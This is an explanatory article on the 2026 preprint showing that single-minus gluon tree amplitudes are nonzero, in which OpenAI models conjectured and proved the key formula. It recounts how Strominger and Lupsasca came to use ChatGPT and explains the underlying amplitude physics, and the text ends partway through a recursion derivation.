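# Andrew Strominger, OpenAI and the gluon preprint: can a chatbot be a co-author?

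## What happened, and what must a reader know first?

On 12 February 2026, four theoretical physicists and a vice president of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, posted a paper about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues showed that a kind of gluon interaction that physicists had often presumed absent can occur under special mathematical conditions. They also said that one OpenAI model had conjectured the paper's key formula and another had proved it. OpenAI published *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) the next day. On 19 February, the Harvard Gazette told the story to a general audience in *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, mostly through Andrew Strominger, the Harvard physicist who took the problem to OpenAI after years of being unimpressed by ChatGPT.

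Strominger visited OpenAI in January 2026. Once the models had produced a formula and a proof, the group spent about a week checking the calculations by hand and writing them up. On 4 March the same five authors posted a sequel, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026), which extended the argument from the strong force to gravity and its hypothetical carriers, gravitons.

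In February the authors posted a preprint, a manuscript that researchers put online without waiting for peer review, in which a journal asks other specialists to judge a paper before accepting it. Physicists usually post theirs on arXiv, a repository with ties to Cornell University that has operated since 1991 and that anyone can read for free. Its moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. In its announcement, OpenAI described the paper as "being submitted for publication" and asked other physicists for comments in the meantime.

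### The five authors

The names stand in alphabetical order, as is usual in theoretical particle physics, so the order gives no clue to who did what.

Alfredo Guevara was a member of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey. Guevara finished a PhD in Canada in 2020, spent the next four years at Harvard as a junior fellow, and works on scattering amplitudes (explained below) and their use in understanding gravity, according to the institute's *Alfredo Guevara*. David Skinner works on much the same mathematics at the University of Cambridge in England. The university lists Skinner as a lecturer and then a reader, a senior academic rank, in its department of applied mathematics and theoretical physics since 2012.

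Alex Lupsasca is a black-hole theorist and a former graduate student of Strominger's, with a Harvard doctorate from 2017. He has been an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee since 2022 and received a New Horizons in Physics Prize in 2024, according to the Simons Foundation's *Alex Lupsasca*. In October 2025 he became the first recruit to OpenAI for Science, which the company set up to apply its models to research. Accounts differ on whether he took leave from Vanderbilt. The Harvard Gazette reported that he did, but Axios' *OpenAI hires black hole physicist in broader science push* (2025) said he was continuing as a professor there, and Vanderbilt University's *Prof. Alex Lupsasca begins research with OpenAI for Science* (2025) also treated the OpenAI work as an addition to his existing research. He lists both affiliations on the preprint.

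Kevin Weil, who signed "on behalf of OpenAI", led OpenAI for Science as a vice president. Before that he was the company's chief product officer, and earlier he ran product development at Instagram and Twitter. Two of the five authors worked for OpenAI, whose models the paper credits. Weil has since left. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported his announcement on 17 April, about two months after the preprint.

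Strominger, born in 1955, is the senior physicist of the group and holds the Gwill E. York chair at Harvard. He is known for work unrelated to AI. In 1996 he and Cumrun Vafa used string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, to give the first microscopic derivation of a black hole's entropy, roughly a count of the hidden arrangements that look the same from outside. Twenty years later, with Stephen Hawking and Malcolm Perry, he proposed that black holes carry "soft hair", faint traces that might preserve information about what fell in. More recently he has helped to found celestial holography, which attempts to describe physics in our universe with a theory defined on the celestial sphere. That programme relies heavily on soft theorems, rules for how an interaction changes as the energy of one particle goes to zero, and one such rule later served as a check on the gluon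 formula. Strominger shared in the 2017 Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics for advances in string theory, quantum gravity and quantum field theory, according to the Breakthrough Prize's *Andrew Strominger*.

### Gluons, amplitudes and diagrams

Protons and neutrons consist of quarks, and gluons carry the strong force that binds the quarks, much as photons carry the electromagnetic force. Unlike photons, which have no electric charge and pass through one another almost undisturbed, gluons carry the charge of their own force, which physicists call colour, and so they scatter off one another. Even a process that involves only gluons is therefore a substantial problem for a theorist. Nobody observes such a process directly. As Dixon (2011) explains in *Scattering amplitudes*, a review of the field, free quarks and gluons never show up in experiments, and detectors register narrow jets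 of other particles instead.

Quantum mechanics predicts only the probabilities of a collision's possible outcomes. To calculate them, physicists compute a scattering amplitude for each combination of incoming and outgoing particles. The amplitude is a complex number, with a size and a phase, and the square of its size gives the probability. It depends on the particles' momenta (their directions and energies) and spins. When the amplitude is zero, the process does not happen.

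The standard method for computing amplitudes uses Feynman diagrams. Each diagram shows one way the particles could get from the initial state to the final one, with lines for particles in flight and junctions where they merge or split. Physicists use fixed rules to translate each diagram into a mathematical expression, then add up all the expressions to get the amplitude. The method can be very accurate. Guevara and colleagues cite agreement between theory and experiment to 14 decimal places, which took physicists over half a century of calculation to reach.

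It is also laborious, because the number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles. For *n* gluons, the sum has on the order of *n*! terms (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*), or about 720 for six gluons and 3.6 million for ten.

Physicists keep the problem manageable by sorting diagrams by their number of loops, or closed circuits. Suppose two gluons merge into one, which then splits into two. This diagram branches like a tree and has no loops. If the middle gluon instead splits into a pair that rejoins before the final split, the diagram has a loop. Each loop adds another factor of the strong coupling, a number that measures the strength of the force and becomes small at high energies, so diagrams with loops act as corrections to those without. A tree-level calculation keeps only the diagrams without loops. It is the simplest approximation to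 the full amplitude, and the only one the gluon preprint uses.

A gluon's helicity is plus if its spin points along its direction of motion and minus if its spin points against it. Since a gluon has no mass and moves at the speed of light, no observer can overtake it and see its motion reversed, so all observers agree on the sign. Dixon explains that theorists, by convention, treat every gluon in a process as outgoing, so they label an incoming gluon with the opposite of its physical helicity. A process with *n* gluons then has *n* plus or minus signs, and the number of minus signs greatly affects how complicated the amplitude is.

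### Two minus signs, and one

The most famous case has exactly two minus gluons and any number of plus gluons. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor gave the tree-level answer for all *n* in a paper two pages long. If the minus gluons are numbers *l* and *m*, the amplitude is

$$A_n = \frac{i\,\langle l\,m\rangle^4}{\prod_{j=1}^{n}\langle j\;\,j{+}1\rangle}.$$

Each angle bracket is a spinor product, a number calculated from the momenta of the two gluons named inside it. For ordinary momenta, its size is the pair's combined energy in the frame where their momenta cancel, and it shrinks to zero as the two gluons become parallel. The ∏ in the denominator multiplies together one bracket for each pair of neighbours around a ring: gluons 1 and 2, gluons 2 and 3, and so on to gluons *n* and 1. Each extra plus gluon adds one bracket, so the formula for ten gluons is hardly longer than the one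 for five, although the sum over diagrams behind it has far more terms.

The Parke–Taylor formula applies to one cyclic ordering of the gluons at a time. To get the complete amplitude, theorists multiply the amplitude for each of the (*n* − 1)! orderings by its colour factor and add the results. They routinely split the problem this way because it separates colour from the dependence on momenta and helicity, which is where the interesting structure is. The gluon preprint also works with one ordering at a time.

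This short answer appears only after huge cancellations between the individual diagrams, and similar cancellations occur elsewhere in the subject. Guevara and colleagues infer that physicists' understanding of the quantum laws is seriously incomplete and that a more efficient formulation must exist. This is why people in the field work so hard to find compact formulas for amplitudes that they could, in principle, already compute by brute force. The Parke–Taylor expressions have also proved useful as building blocks for amplitudes with more minus signs.

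According to Dixon's review, tree amplitudes with no minus gluon, or just one, are zero, and the two-minus amplitudes are the simplest that do not vanish. Dixon explains the zeros using supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that pairs each force-carrying particle with a matter-like partner. Experiments have not found such partners for gluons, but at tree level gluon amplitudes are identical to those of a highly supersymmetric theory, so the relations that force amplitudes to vanish in that theory also hold for ordinary gluons. The argument does not extend to loops, which in general produce nonzero single-minus amplitudes.

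Physicists already knew of one exception. Dixon notes that a single-minus tree amplitude with only three gluons can be nonzero if the momenta are allowed to take complex values, which no real particle has but theorists constantly use in calculations. With more gluons, the amplitude was "often presumed to vanish", as Guevara and colleagues put it. They show that it can be nonzero when the momenta align in a special way, called the half-collinear regime. This alignment is possible with complex momenta or in Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, instead of our one of time and three of space.

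### The two OpenAI models

ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's large language models, programs that learn to write text, including mathematics, by training on vast quantities of it. Two OpenAI systems contributed to the gluon preprint, and they differ in who could use them and how long they worked.

GPT-5.2 Pro, which conjectured the general formula, was publicly available. According to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI GPT-5.2 Derives New Theoretical Physics Result in Landmark AI Discovery*, the GPT-5.2 family came out on 11 December 2025, and the Pro variant uses more computing time on a hard question than the standard one. The Harvard Gazette instead places the release of GPT-5.2 Pro in August 2025, when Lupsasca tried it and changed his mind about AI. That must have been an earlier model, because The Decoder reported that GPT-5 Pro won him over.

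OpenAI had not released the system that proved the formula. In the preprint it is "a new internal OpenAI model", in the company's announcement it is "an internal scaffolded version of GPT‑5.2", and Strominger calls it "Super Chat". Scaffolding is software around a model that organises its work, for instance by dividing a task into steps and returning earlier results to the model to check or extend. By OpenAI's description, the internal model was related to the public one and had extra software for long tasks, but the preprint's wording could also describe a separately trained model. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement what the scaffold consisted of, but it did say that the system worked on the problem for roughly 12 hours and arrived at the same formula and a proof. Physicists elsewhere could try the gluon problem on GPT-5.2 Pro, but they needed an invitation from OpenAI, as Strominger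 did, to use the internal model.

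## How did Strominger come to work with ChatGPT?

When Strominger first tried using ChatGPT for physics, it gave him clever-sounding answers that did not hold up when he examined them, according to the Harvard Gazette. When his former student Lupsasca interrupted a promising academic career in autumn 2025 to work for OpenAI, Strominger was sceptical and told him that physics needed him more than Silicon Valley did. A few months later, Strominger flew to OpenAI to work on a problem he had been unable to solve.

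Strominger usually works on three or four problems at once and makes slow but steady progress on each. He had stalled on this one. About a year earlier, he, Guevara and Skinner had noticed a gap in the standard argument that single-minus gluon amplitudes vanish, and they wanted to know what the amplitudes were if not zero. Guevara worked them out by hand for small numbers of gluons, but the expressions grew so fast that the one for six gluons had 32 terms. "Clearly a more concise formula is needed!" Guevara and colleagues wrote directly beneath it in the preprint.

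They had some reason to hope for a simpler formula. The Parke–Taylor formula had reduced a similarly messy expression to a single line, in a case that looked harder. But nobody can tell in advance whether an expression will simplify, so a physicist who has searched for months without success does not know whether to keep going. In spring 2025 the group entered Guevara's expression into ChatGPT, but "it just fumbled," Strominger told the Gazette.

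### How Lupsasca changed his mind

Lupsasca at first had much the same opinion of ChatGPT. In early 2025 he had tried only the free version, and he considered it useful mainly for proofreading grant proposals. He did not think it could do the hard part of his job. *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026), a profile that OpenAI published ten days before the gluon preprint, mentions a second use, turning rough drafts of papers into clean scientific prose.

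Then Lupsasca got stuck on a differential equation for the magnetic field around a pulsar, a spinning neutron star. Such equations can often be solved only with a special identity, a formula that rewrites one expression as another, and Lupsasca compares finding the right one to pulling a trick out of a hat. A friend who paid for a stronger version of ChatGPT suggested trying the problem on it. The model solved it in 11 minutes using an identity from an obscure Norwegian mathematical journal of the 1950s, though its answer contained a typo.

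The Gazette calls this model "ChatGPT-3", almost certainly a mishearing of o3, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning. Lupsasca named o3 when he told his story at length on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. The hosts recorded the episode in mid-March, about a month after the preprint came out, and released it in May. Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* is their summary of the episode, and StationLM's *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026) is an automated transcript. In the episode, Lupsasca recalls that o3 spent 11 minutes on a calculation that would have taken him days, presumably the same one.

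Lupsasca kept testing the models. One question from general relativity asked for the strength of the magnetic field at a black hole's event horizon, or edge, in a textbook model of the electromagnetic field near the black hole. According to OpenAI's profile, a beginning graduate student might need hours to work this out, and the AI model gave a full derivation in seconds. He also noticed that the models often reached correct answers in unfamiliar mathematical language.

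A test on his own research changed Lupsasca's mind. In June 2025 he had posted a paper about why black holes have no tides. The Moon's gravity deforms the Earth and its oceans, and physicists measure the strength of such a response with quantities called Love numbers, after the mathematician Augustus Love. For a black hole these numbers are zero. Lupsasca traced this to hidden symmetries in the equation that describes small disturbances of a black hole. These symmetries are operations that turn any solution of the equation into another solution. He was proud of the result and thought only a handful of people in the world could have found it.

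GPT-5 came out that August. Lupsasca met Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who told him to give the Pro version a really hard problem. As Lupsasca tells it in StationLM's transcript, the test went like this:

1. He gave the model his black-hole equation and asked for its symmetries, without hinting that it had any. After five minutes the model answered that there were none, which was wrong.
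2. Chen suggested something easier, so Lupsasca asked for the symmetries of the corresponding equation in empty, flat space. These were already known, and he had warmed up on the same case when he was writing his paper. The model found all three in about nine minutes.
3. In the same chat, he asked the original question again. This time the model thought for 18 minutes and returned the symmetries in his paper.

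The training data for GPT-5 ended before the paper appeared, Lupsasca said, so the model could not simply have repeated it.

Shorter accounts tend to leave out the false start. The Gazette, which misnames the model as GPT-5.2 Pro, says it reproduced the work in less than 30 minutes. That fits the second and third steps but not all three. OpenAI's profile gives the time as about 18 minutes "with minimal guidance". The Latent Space hosts mention the wrong answer and the warm-up, but they give the time as 11 minutes, probably because they confused it with the o3 calculation.

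Lupsasca recognised the model's first answer as wrong only because he already knew the right one. A physicist with an open question might have believed it and moved on. The false start may also help explain why ChatGPT failed at the gluon problem in spring 2025 and succeeded the following January. Strominger credits the newer model, which he calls "a whole new ballgame", and that is surely most of the explanation. But Lupsasca had seen that what he asked a model between two attempts at the same question could change its answer from wrong to right. By January the gluon group had both a better model and someone who had spent months learning how to use it.

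Lupsasca thinks most people missed how much had changed. He remembers GPT-5 getting a lukewarm reception on Twitter, where people complained that it was no better at writing email. Earlier models could already write email, so there was little room to improve. The gains were in difficult technical work that few users tried. Strominger had tried such work, but with earlier models.

### A job at OpenAI, and an invitation

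After the black-hole test, Lupsasca decided that AI was the most significant change in theoretical physics in his lifetime and that he should not stay out of it. He approached OpenAI about working there. The Gazette reported that the company had focused on making its models good at writing code and had not specifically taught them advanced physics, which they had learned from their general training text. OpenAI brought forward the launch of OpenAI for Science, a programme to hire specialists who would strengthen the models' reasoning, beginning with mathematics and theoretical physics.

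Lupsasca joined OpenAI in October 2025. He said on the podcast that the move was easy because he was on sabbatical. Accounts differ on whether he took leave from Vanderbilt, possibly because a professor on sabbatical keeps the position but is free of its usual duties.

Part of his work at OpenAI was to make the models better at physics. He had also been showing them to sceptical colleagues, and OpenAI's profile gives two examples. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, a colleague offered a homework problem that normally takes PhD students a week, and the model produced a detailed solution in minutes. In Aspen, Colorado, the astrophysicist Eliot Quataert tried to trick it with a puzzle about a brief signal from space. The model correctly identified the source as a magnetar, a neutron star with an extremely strong magnetic field, then proposed follow-up observations and drafted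 an abstract. Both demonstrations were impressive, but the person asking could already judge the answer.

By winter Lupsasca thought the models were good enough to try real research problems, and he called Strominger first. He did not expect much. He said on the podcast that he planned to invite a different physicist every month until something worked. If an attempt failed, OpenAI would learn why and could use the failure to improve its models. Strominger, who risked little more than a trip to San Francisco, did not expect a breakthrough either, but he was curious enough to accept.

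According to the Gazette, Strominger wanted a problem that a serious joint effort had failed to solve but that physicists understood well enough to state clearly to a machine. The single-minus amplitudes met both conditions. Strominger, Guevara and Skinner had already established that the amplitudes need not vanish, and under what circumstances. They had explicit results for up to six gluons but no short formula that worked for any number.

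The problem also had the advantage that the group could test any formula a model proposed. They had a recursion relation, a rule that builds the amplitude for many gluons out of those for fewer. In the black-hole test, Lupsasca had needed the published answer to catch the model's mistake. Nobody knew the answer to the gluon problem, but the group could still have caught a wrong formula. The subject also mattered to Strominger. When Lupsasca asked for a problem, Strominger replied that he had the perfect one and that it connected to many other things he was working on.

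### Before or after the plane landed?

According to the Gazette, Strominger visited OpenAI in January 2026 to pose his problem to the company's powerful in-house model, and came away with a solution. But Lupsasca said on the podcast that the group began the week before the visit and solved the problem with ChatGPT before Strominger "even got off the plane", which greatly surprised them both. During that week, Lupsasca, Strominger, Guevara and Skinner tried different approaches in many separate chats and shared the results with each other.

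A third version appears in the preprint's acknowledgments, where Strominger thanks OpenAI for its hospitality and describes the company as the place "where this project was completed". Lupsasca, who wrote OpenAI's announcement of the result, gave the order of the steps there but did not mention the visit.

Most of this can be reconciled. GPT-5.2 Pro, the model that proposed the formula, was publicly available, so the physicists could have used it from their own desks before Strominger travelled. They could then have spent the visit and the days after it checking the formula by hand and writing the paper. "Completed" in the preprint would refer to the whole project, and "solved" on the podcast to the formula.

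The date of the proof is harder to settle. Lupsasca said that the public model could not prove its own guess, so the group gave the problem to the internal model, which worked for 12 hours. He did not say whether that happened before or after Strominger arrived. The Latent Space hosts wrote that ChatGPT had "fully solved" the problem within the week, which would put the proof before the visit too. That is possible, since Lupsasca worked at OpenAI and could use the internal model without Strominger there. But this is the hosts' summary, and they misreport the time for the black-hole test in the same notes.

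Lupsasca's account of how the work began is probably better than the Gazette's. He took part, spoke within about two months of the events, and described the exchanges with the model in some detail. The Gazette published sooner and interviewed both men, but it had to fit a year of events into a short article for general readers, and it got two model names wrong.

The two accounts give different pictures of Strominger's change of mind. The Gazette's version is close to a staged test, in which a doubter asks a machine a hard question and gets the answer. If Lupsasca is right, Strominger was already using ChatGPT before he became OpenAI's guest, as one of several physicists who spent days prompting it, reading its replies and deciding what to ask next. This version is less dramatic and looks more like an ordinary collaboration.

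Everyone who has told this story in detail had some stake in it. The Gazette is Harvard's own news outlet, writing about a Harvard professor and two former Harvard fellows. OpenAI's pages advertise its product. Lupsasca was an OpenAI employee when he appeared on the podcast, whose hosts were openly enthusiastic. The account of how the physicists were won over therefore comes almost entirely from people who were won over. That doesn't make it false, and Lupsasca volunteered details that reflect poorly on the models, including the black-hole false start. The Gazette quotes only Strominger and Lupsasca, not Skinner or Guevara, who did the hardest calculations by hand. On the podcast, Lupsasca called Guevara the unsung hero of the project.

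### "We have to retool"

Strominger called the result "incredible". The AI had quickly reasoned through a problem that he was not sure he could have solved himself without unlimited time. But he told the Gazette that, without the AI, the physicists might have found a clever trick the next day or might never have found one.

He also said that at one moment he felt he was working with "a creative person" and not just a machine doing calculations, but immediately added that this was "all psychological". Lupsasca went further on the podcast, saying the model did things that were new and surprising to him, which felt like working with a creative collaborator.

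Lupsasca recalled talking with the mathematician Terence Tao at the University of California, Los Angeles, a couple of weeks before the recording. As he understood it, Tao had not yet seen AI take a creative step in mathematics, because proofs that first looked original had later turned out to draw on some obscure reference. Lupsasca's pulsar equation fits that description very well, since the model solved it with a forgotten identity from a Norwegian journal. Finding the right identity in the published literature is still a great help to a physicist who is stuck, even if it isn't creative. Lupsasca said that his bar for creativity is lower than Tao's, and that people may not be doing anything very different when they have ideas.

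After Strominger returned to Harvard, people asked him whether AI might make him obsolete. "Call it vanity. I think I'm irreplaceable," he told the Gazette. He expects AI to let physicists do more as long as they "retool", which he thinks good scientists have to do all the time.

Lupsasca's own habits illustrate what retooling can involve. He says he used to plan a route through a problem carefully before calculating, because he had limited time and energy for hard calculations. Now he can start ten chats, have each try a different route, and look at the results. He compares the chats to scouts, because they sometimes make mistakes, but following a path they have marked is much easier than finding it alone. When two results seem to contradict each other, he asks the model and often learns that he forgot something. Before, he might have puzzled over the contradiction for days. He thinks professors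 are well prepared for this way of working, because they already spend much of their time deciding which question to give to which student, and in how much detail.

That suggests one reading of "irreplaceable". Lupsasca said that a competent physicist can learn any tool a problem requires, and that a great one knows which question to ask. He put the models of early 2026 in the first group, like a graduate student with extraordinary technical skill who needs a precisely stated problem. Strominger and his colleagues had supplied such a problem. But Lupsasca also described an experiment that makes the distinction seem less clear. He gave ChatGPT Pro a page of one of the group's papers and asked for the three best follow-up questions, and its choices matched his own.

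OpenAI announced in *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) that Strominger and the same co-authors had written another paper, using GPT-5.2 Pro to help find a related result in quantum gravity. According to Lupsasca, the model did nearly all of the mathematics, and Strominger wrote the abstract and introduction, which set the problem in a wider context than the model's generic draft had. Strominger also wanted to know how the new amplitudes behave under the symmetries he studies in celestial holography. The model's draft had not covered this, so the group led ChatGPT through it in a separate chat and added a section on it.

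By autumn his change of mind no longer looked unusual. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reported that Edward Witten, the most-cited living theorist, had credited Anthropic's Claude Opus in recent papers. Juan Maldacena, whom the gluon authors thank for useful discussions, had acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers that year. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin kept AI agents running around the clock on an expensive ChatGPT subscription that OpenAI provides for free.

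The models had also become much better at hard but clearly stated problems, the kind Strominger had looked for. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, India, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with a single prompt each, at an average cost of less than three dollars per correct answer. In several cases where the model seemed to have failed, the mistake was in the physicists' solution. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version of the test, because the contributors had already given him the hardest problems they could.

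## What is the gluon formula, and why is it true?

The formula covers a process in which one gluon with minus helicity comes in and any number of gluons with plus helicity go out. Once physicists divide out the factors that all such processes share, the result is always 1, −1 or 0, whereas the textbook answer is always 0.

The textbook proof holds for almost all momenta. It fails only when the gluons line up in a way that is impossible in our spacetime. Physicists describe that alignment by splitting each gluon's momentum into two halves.

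### Two spinors for every gluon

A particle's momentum has four components: its energy, and its momentum in three directions. Theorists often arrange them in a two-by-two matrix whose determinant is the square of the particle's mass. A gluon has no mass, so the determinant is zero, and a matrix with zero determinant always splits into a column of two numbers multiplied by a row of two numbers. The column and the row are the gluon's two spinors, λ and λ̃. With a convenient choice of axes and scale, gluon *i* has

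$$\lambda_i=(1,\,y_i),\qquad \tilde\lambda_i=\omega_i\,(1,\,z_i).$$

The number ω acts as the gluon's energy, while *y* and *z* together fix its direction of travel. Each pair of gluons then has two brackets, an angle bracket and a square bracket:

$$\langle ij\rangle = y_i-y_j,\qquad [ij]=\omega_i\,\omega_j\,(z_i-z_j).$$

Both brackets change sign when you swap *i* and *j*. Their product is the square of the pair's total momentum, (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)², which is zero whenever either bracket is zero.

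In our spacetime, *z* is the complex conjugate of *y*, so two gluons with the same *y* also have the same *z*. Their two brackets are then both zero, and the gluons travel in the same direction. Klein space has two dimensions of time, and its momentum matrix contains only real numbers. There *y* and *z* are independent, so two gluons can have the same *y* but different *z*.

In the half-collinear regime, all the gluons have the same *y*. Every angle bracket is zero, but the square brackets can take any values that momentum conservation allows. The regime is called "half-collinear" because the gluons are parallel in one spinor but not the other. Complex momenta also allow this alignment, because *y* and *z* are then independent complex numbers. Physical particles cannot reach it, as Miller (2026) points out in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*,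 a set of notes on the simplified theories in which these amplitudes arise.

### Why the textbooks give zero

The usual argument requires almost no calculation. It concerns polarisation vectors, which describe how each gluon's field is oriented. A tree amplitude for *n* gluons contains each gluon's polarisation vector exactly once. Since the amplitude is a number and not a vector, each polarisation vector has to form a dot product with something, either a momentum or another polarisation vector. *TASI Lectures on Scattering Amplitudes* (2017), a set of notes for graduate students, gives the argument in roughly this form:

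1. A tree diagram with *n* gluons has at most *n* − 3 internal lines, and each internal line divides the expression by the square of a momentum. The whole amplitude must have the units of momentum to the power 4 − *n*. The numerator can therefore contain at most 2(*n* − 3) + (4 − *n*) = *n* − 2 momenta.
2. There are *n* polarisation vectors and at most *n* − 2 momenta to pair them with. At least two polarisation vectors are left over and must pair with each other, so every term contains a dot product of two polarisation vectors.
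3. Polarisation vectors are not unique. A theorist can add any multiple of a gluon's own momentum to its polarisation vector without changing the amplitude, and makes this choice by picking a reference spinor. If all the plus gluons use the same reference spinor, the dot product of any two of their polarisation vectors is zero. If that spinor is also the λ of the minus gluon, their dot products with the minus gluon's polarisation vector are zero too.
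4. Every term now contains a factor of zero, so the amplitude vanishes.

The loophole is in the third step. The polarisation vector of plus gluon *a*, with reference spinor *r*, is proportional to

$$\frac{r\,\tilde\lambda_a}{\langle r\,a\rangle}.$$

If gluon 1 is the minus gluon and *r* is its λ, the denominator is ⟨1*a*⟩, which is zero in the half-collinear regime, so the polarisation vector is infinite. Guevara and colleagues, restating the argument for gravity, say the required choice is obstructed. One can choose a different reference spinor, but then the dot products with the minus gluon's polarisation vector need not be zero, and the proof fails.

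Some authors now state the restriction explicitly. For example, after the usual proof, *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) stresses that single-minus amplitudes vanish for generic kinematics, meaning momenta with no special alignment. By contrast, amplitudes in which every gluon has plus helicity vanish for all momenta.

### Zero times infinity

A gap in a proof that something is zero does not make it nonzero. Miller's notes contain a second derivation that gives a better idea of what to expect. Miller first adds up all the tree diagrams in which plus gluons 1 to *k* merge into one temporary gluon. Up to constants, the sum collapses to

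$$J=\frac{1}{\langle \alpha 1\rangle\,\langle 12\rangle\,\langle 23\rangle\cdots\langle k{-}1,\,k\rangle\,\langle \alpha k\rangle},$$

where α is a reference spinor. It closely resembles the Parke–Taylor formula. To turn *J* into an amplitude with one minus gluon, Miller multiplies it by *P*², the square of the temporary gluon's momentum, and then sets *P*² to zero, since a real gluon has no mass. Nothing in *J* cancels the factor of *P*², so the result is zero. But if all the angle brackets vanish, *J* is infinite, and the product is zero times infinity.

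This also explains the known exception for three gluons. Miller notes that when three massless momenta add up to zero, either all three λ spinors are proportional or all three λ̃ spinors are. In the first case the gluons must be half-collinear, so the old three-gluon amplitude is the smallest member of the new family. With four or more gluons, momentum conservation no longer forces them to be half-collinear, and physicists had little reason to study the case where they are.

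To find the value of zero times infinity, the physicists had to restore a detail that people usually drop from tree calculations. An internal line with momentum *p* strictly contributes 1/(*p*² + iε), where ε is a tiny positive number that goes to zero at the end. The iε makes no difference unless *p*² is zero, but in the half-collinear regime *p*² is zero for every internal line. The gluon preprint starts from this identity, which holds for any real numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂ other than zero:

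$$\delta(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)\left(\frac{a_2}{b_1+i\varepsilon}+\frac{a_1}{b_2+i\varepsilon}\right)=\frac{\mathrm{sg}(a_1)+\mathrm{sg}(a_2)}{2i}\;\delta(b_1)\,\delta(b_2).$$

The symbol sg gives the sign of a number, 1 if the number is positive and −1 if it is negative. A delta function δ(*x*) is zero except at *x* = 0, where it has an infinitely narrow spike of fixed area (2π in the preprint's convention).

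If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are not zero, the two fractions add up to (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂)/(*b*₁*b*₂). The delta function on the left requires the numerator to be zero, so the terms cancel, as the diagrams do in the textbook case. At *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 0 the cancellation fails and a spike remains. Its strength depends only on the signs of *a*₁ and *a*₂, so the final formula contains only signs.

For four gluons, this identity gives the complete answer. Consider gluons 1, 2 and 3 merging into gluon 4. In one diagram gluons 1 and 2 merge first, and in the other gluons 2 and 3 do. Take *b*₁ = (*p*₁ + *p*₂)² and *b*₂ = (*p*₂ + *p*₃)², the squared momenta of the internal lines in the two diagrams. The condition that gluon 4 has no mass is then *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = 0, with

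$$a_1=\frac{[12]+[13]}{[12]},\qquad a_2=\frac{[13]+[23]}{[23]}.$$

Momentum conservation turns [12] + [13] into [41], and [13] + [23] into [34]. After some tidying up, the identity yields the preprint's equation 30:

$$A_{1234}=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{sg}_{12}\,\mathrm{sg}_{34}+\mathrm{sg}_{23}\,\mathrm{sg}_{41}\big),$$

where sg₁₂ is short for the sign of [12], and so on. Physicists call *A* the stripped amplitude, because it leaves out the delta functions and some standard factors. It comes out the same whichever of the four gluons has minus helicity.

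*Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (Heuveline, Ruzziconi and colleagues, 2026) later obtained the same expression from a different starting point. It studies gluons in a curved space with a boundary, calculates how the fields on that boundary are correlated, and recovers the flat-space amplitude from the term that becomes infinite when the total energy goes to zero. For ordinary momenta, the two contributions in this calculation cancel. In the half-collinear regime, with the iε in place, the calculation gives equation 30. Strominger, one of the paper's four authors, is also an author of the preprint, so this was not an outside check, but the calculation does not rely on the preprint's derivation.

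### What kind of answer a spike is

The full amplitude for *n* gluons is the stripped amplitude multiplied by a delta function for each of the *n* − 1 brackets ⟨12⟩ to ⟨1*n*⟩, and by two more that conserve the remaining part of the momentum. That makes *n* + 1 conditions, whereas an ordinary amplitude has only four, one for each component of momentum. For three gluons both counts are four, which also shows why that case was never in dispute. Each additional gluon adds one more condition, so the amplitude is confined to an increasingly restricted set of the possible momenta.

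Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) argue in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* that theorists can't ignore such spikes, because they follow from the standard rules for Feynman diagrams. In Klein space, the more familiar amplitudes with two minus gluons have them too. People rarely notice, because those amplitudes also have an ordinary part that is nonzero for generic momenta. Single-minus amplitudes are unusual only because their ordinary part is zero, which leaves just the spike.

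Brandhuber and colleagues also qualify the preprint's statement that the amplitudes are nonzero "in Klein space or for complexified momenta". The alignment exists in both settings. But as an ordinary function of complex momenta, without the iε, the amplitude is exactly zero, as in the textbooks. The delta functions appear only when the momenta are restricted to real values, as in Klein space. The textbook statement and the preprint's title are therefore both correct, because they refer to slightly different mathematical objects.

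The distinction may help explain why the result went unnoticed for so long. Since the mid-2000s, many theorists have computed tree amplitudes with the BCFW recursion, named after Britto, Cachazo, Feng and Witten. It treats an amplitude as a function of complex momenta and reconstructs it from the places where it becomes infinite. The method discards the iε, so it cannot produce the spikes. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* lists how to include such special alignments systematically in recursion relations as an open problem.

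### An older recursion, and answers that keep growing

The physicists turned instead to a recursion that Frits Berends and Walter Giele published in 1988, which amounts to adding up Feynman diagrams in an efficient order. Let *F* stand for the sum of all diagrams in which a consecutive group of plus gluons merges into one. For a single gluon, *F* = 1. For a longer group,

$$F(1,\ldots,m)=\frac{1}{P^2+i\varepsilon}\;\sum_{L,\,R}\,[L,R]\;F(L)\,F(R).$$

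Here *P* is the total momentum of gluons 1 to *m*. At the last junction in any diagram, a left-hand group *L* and a right-hand group *R* meet. The sum runs over every possible dividing point between them. The square bracket uses the total λ̃ of each group, and the fraction in front accounts for the line that leaves the junction. To get the amplitude for *n* gluons, a physicist computes *F* for *n* − 1 of them, removes the final fraction and requires the last gluon to be massless.

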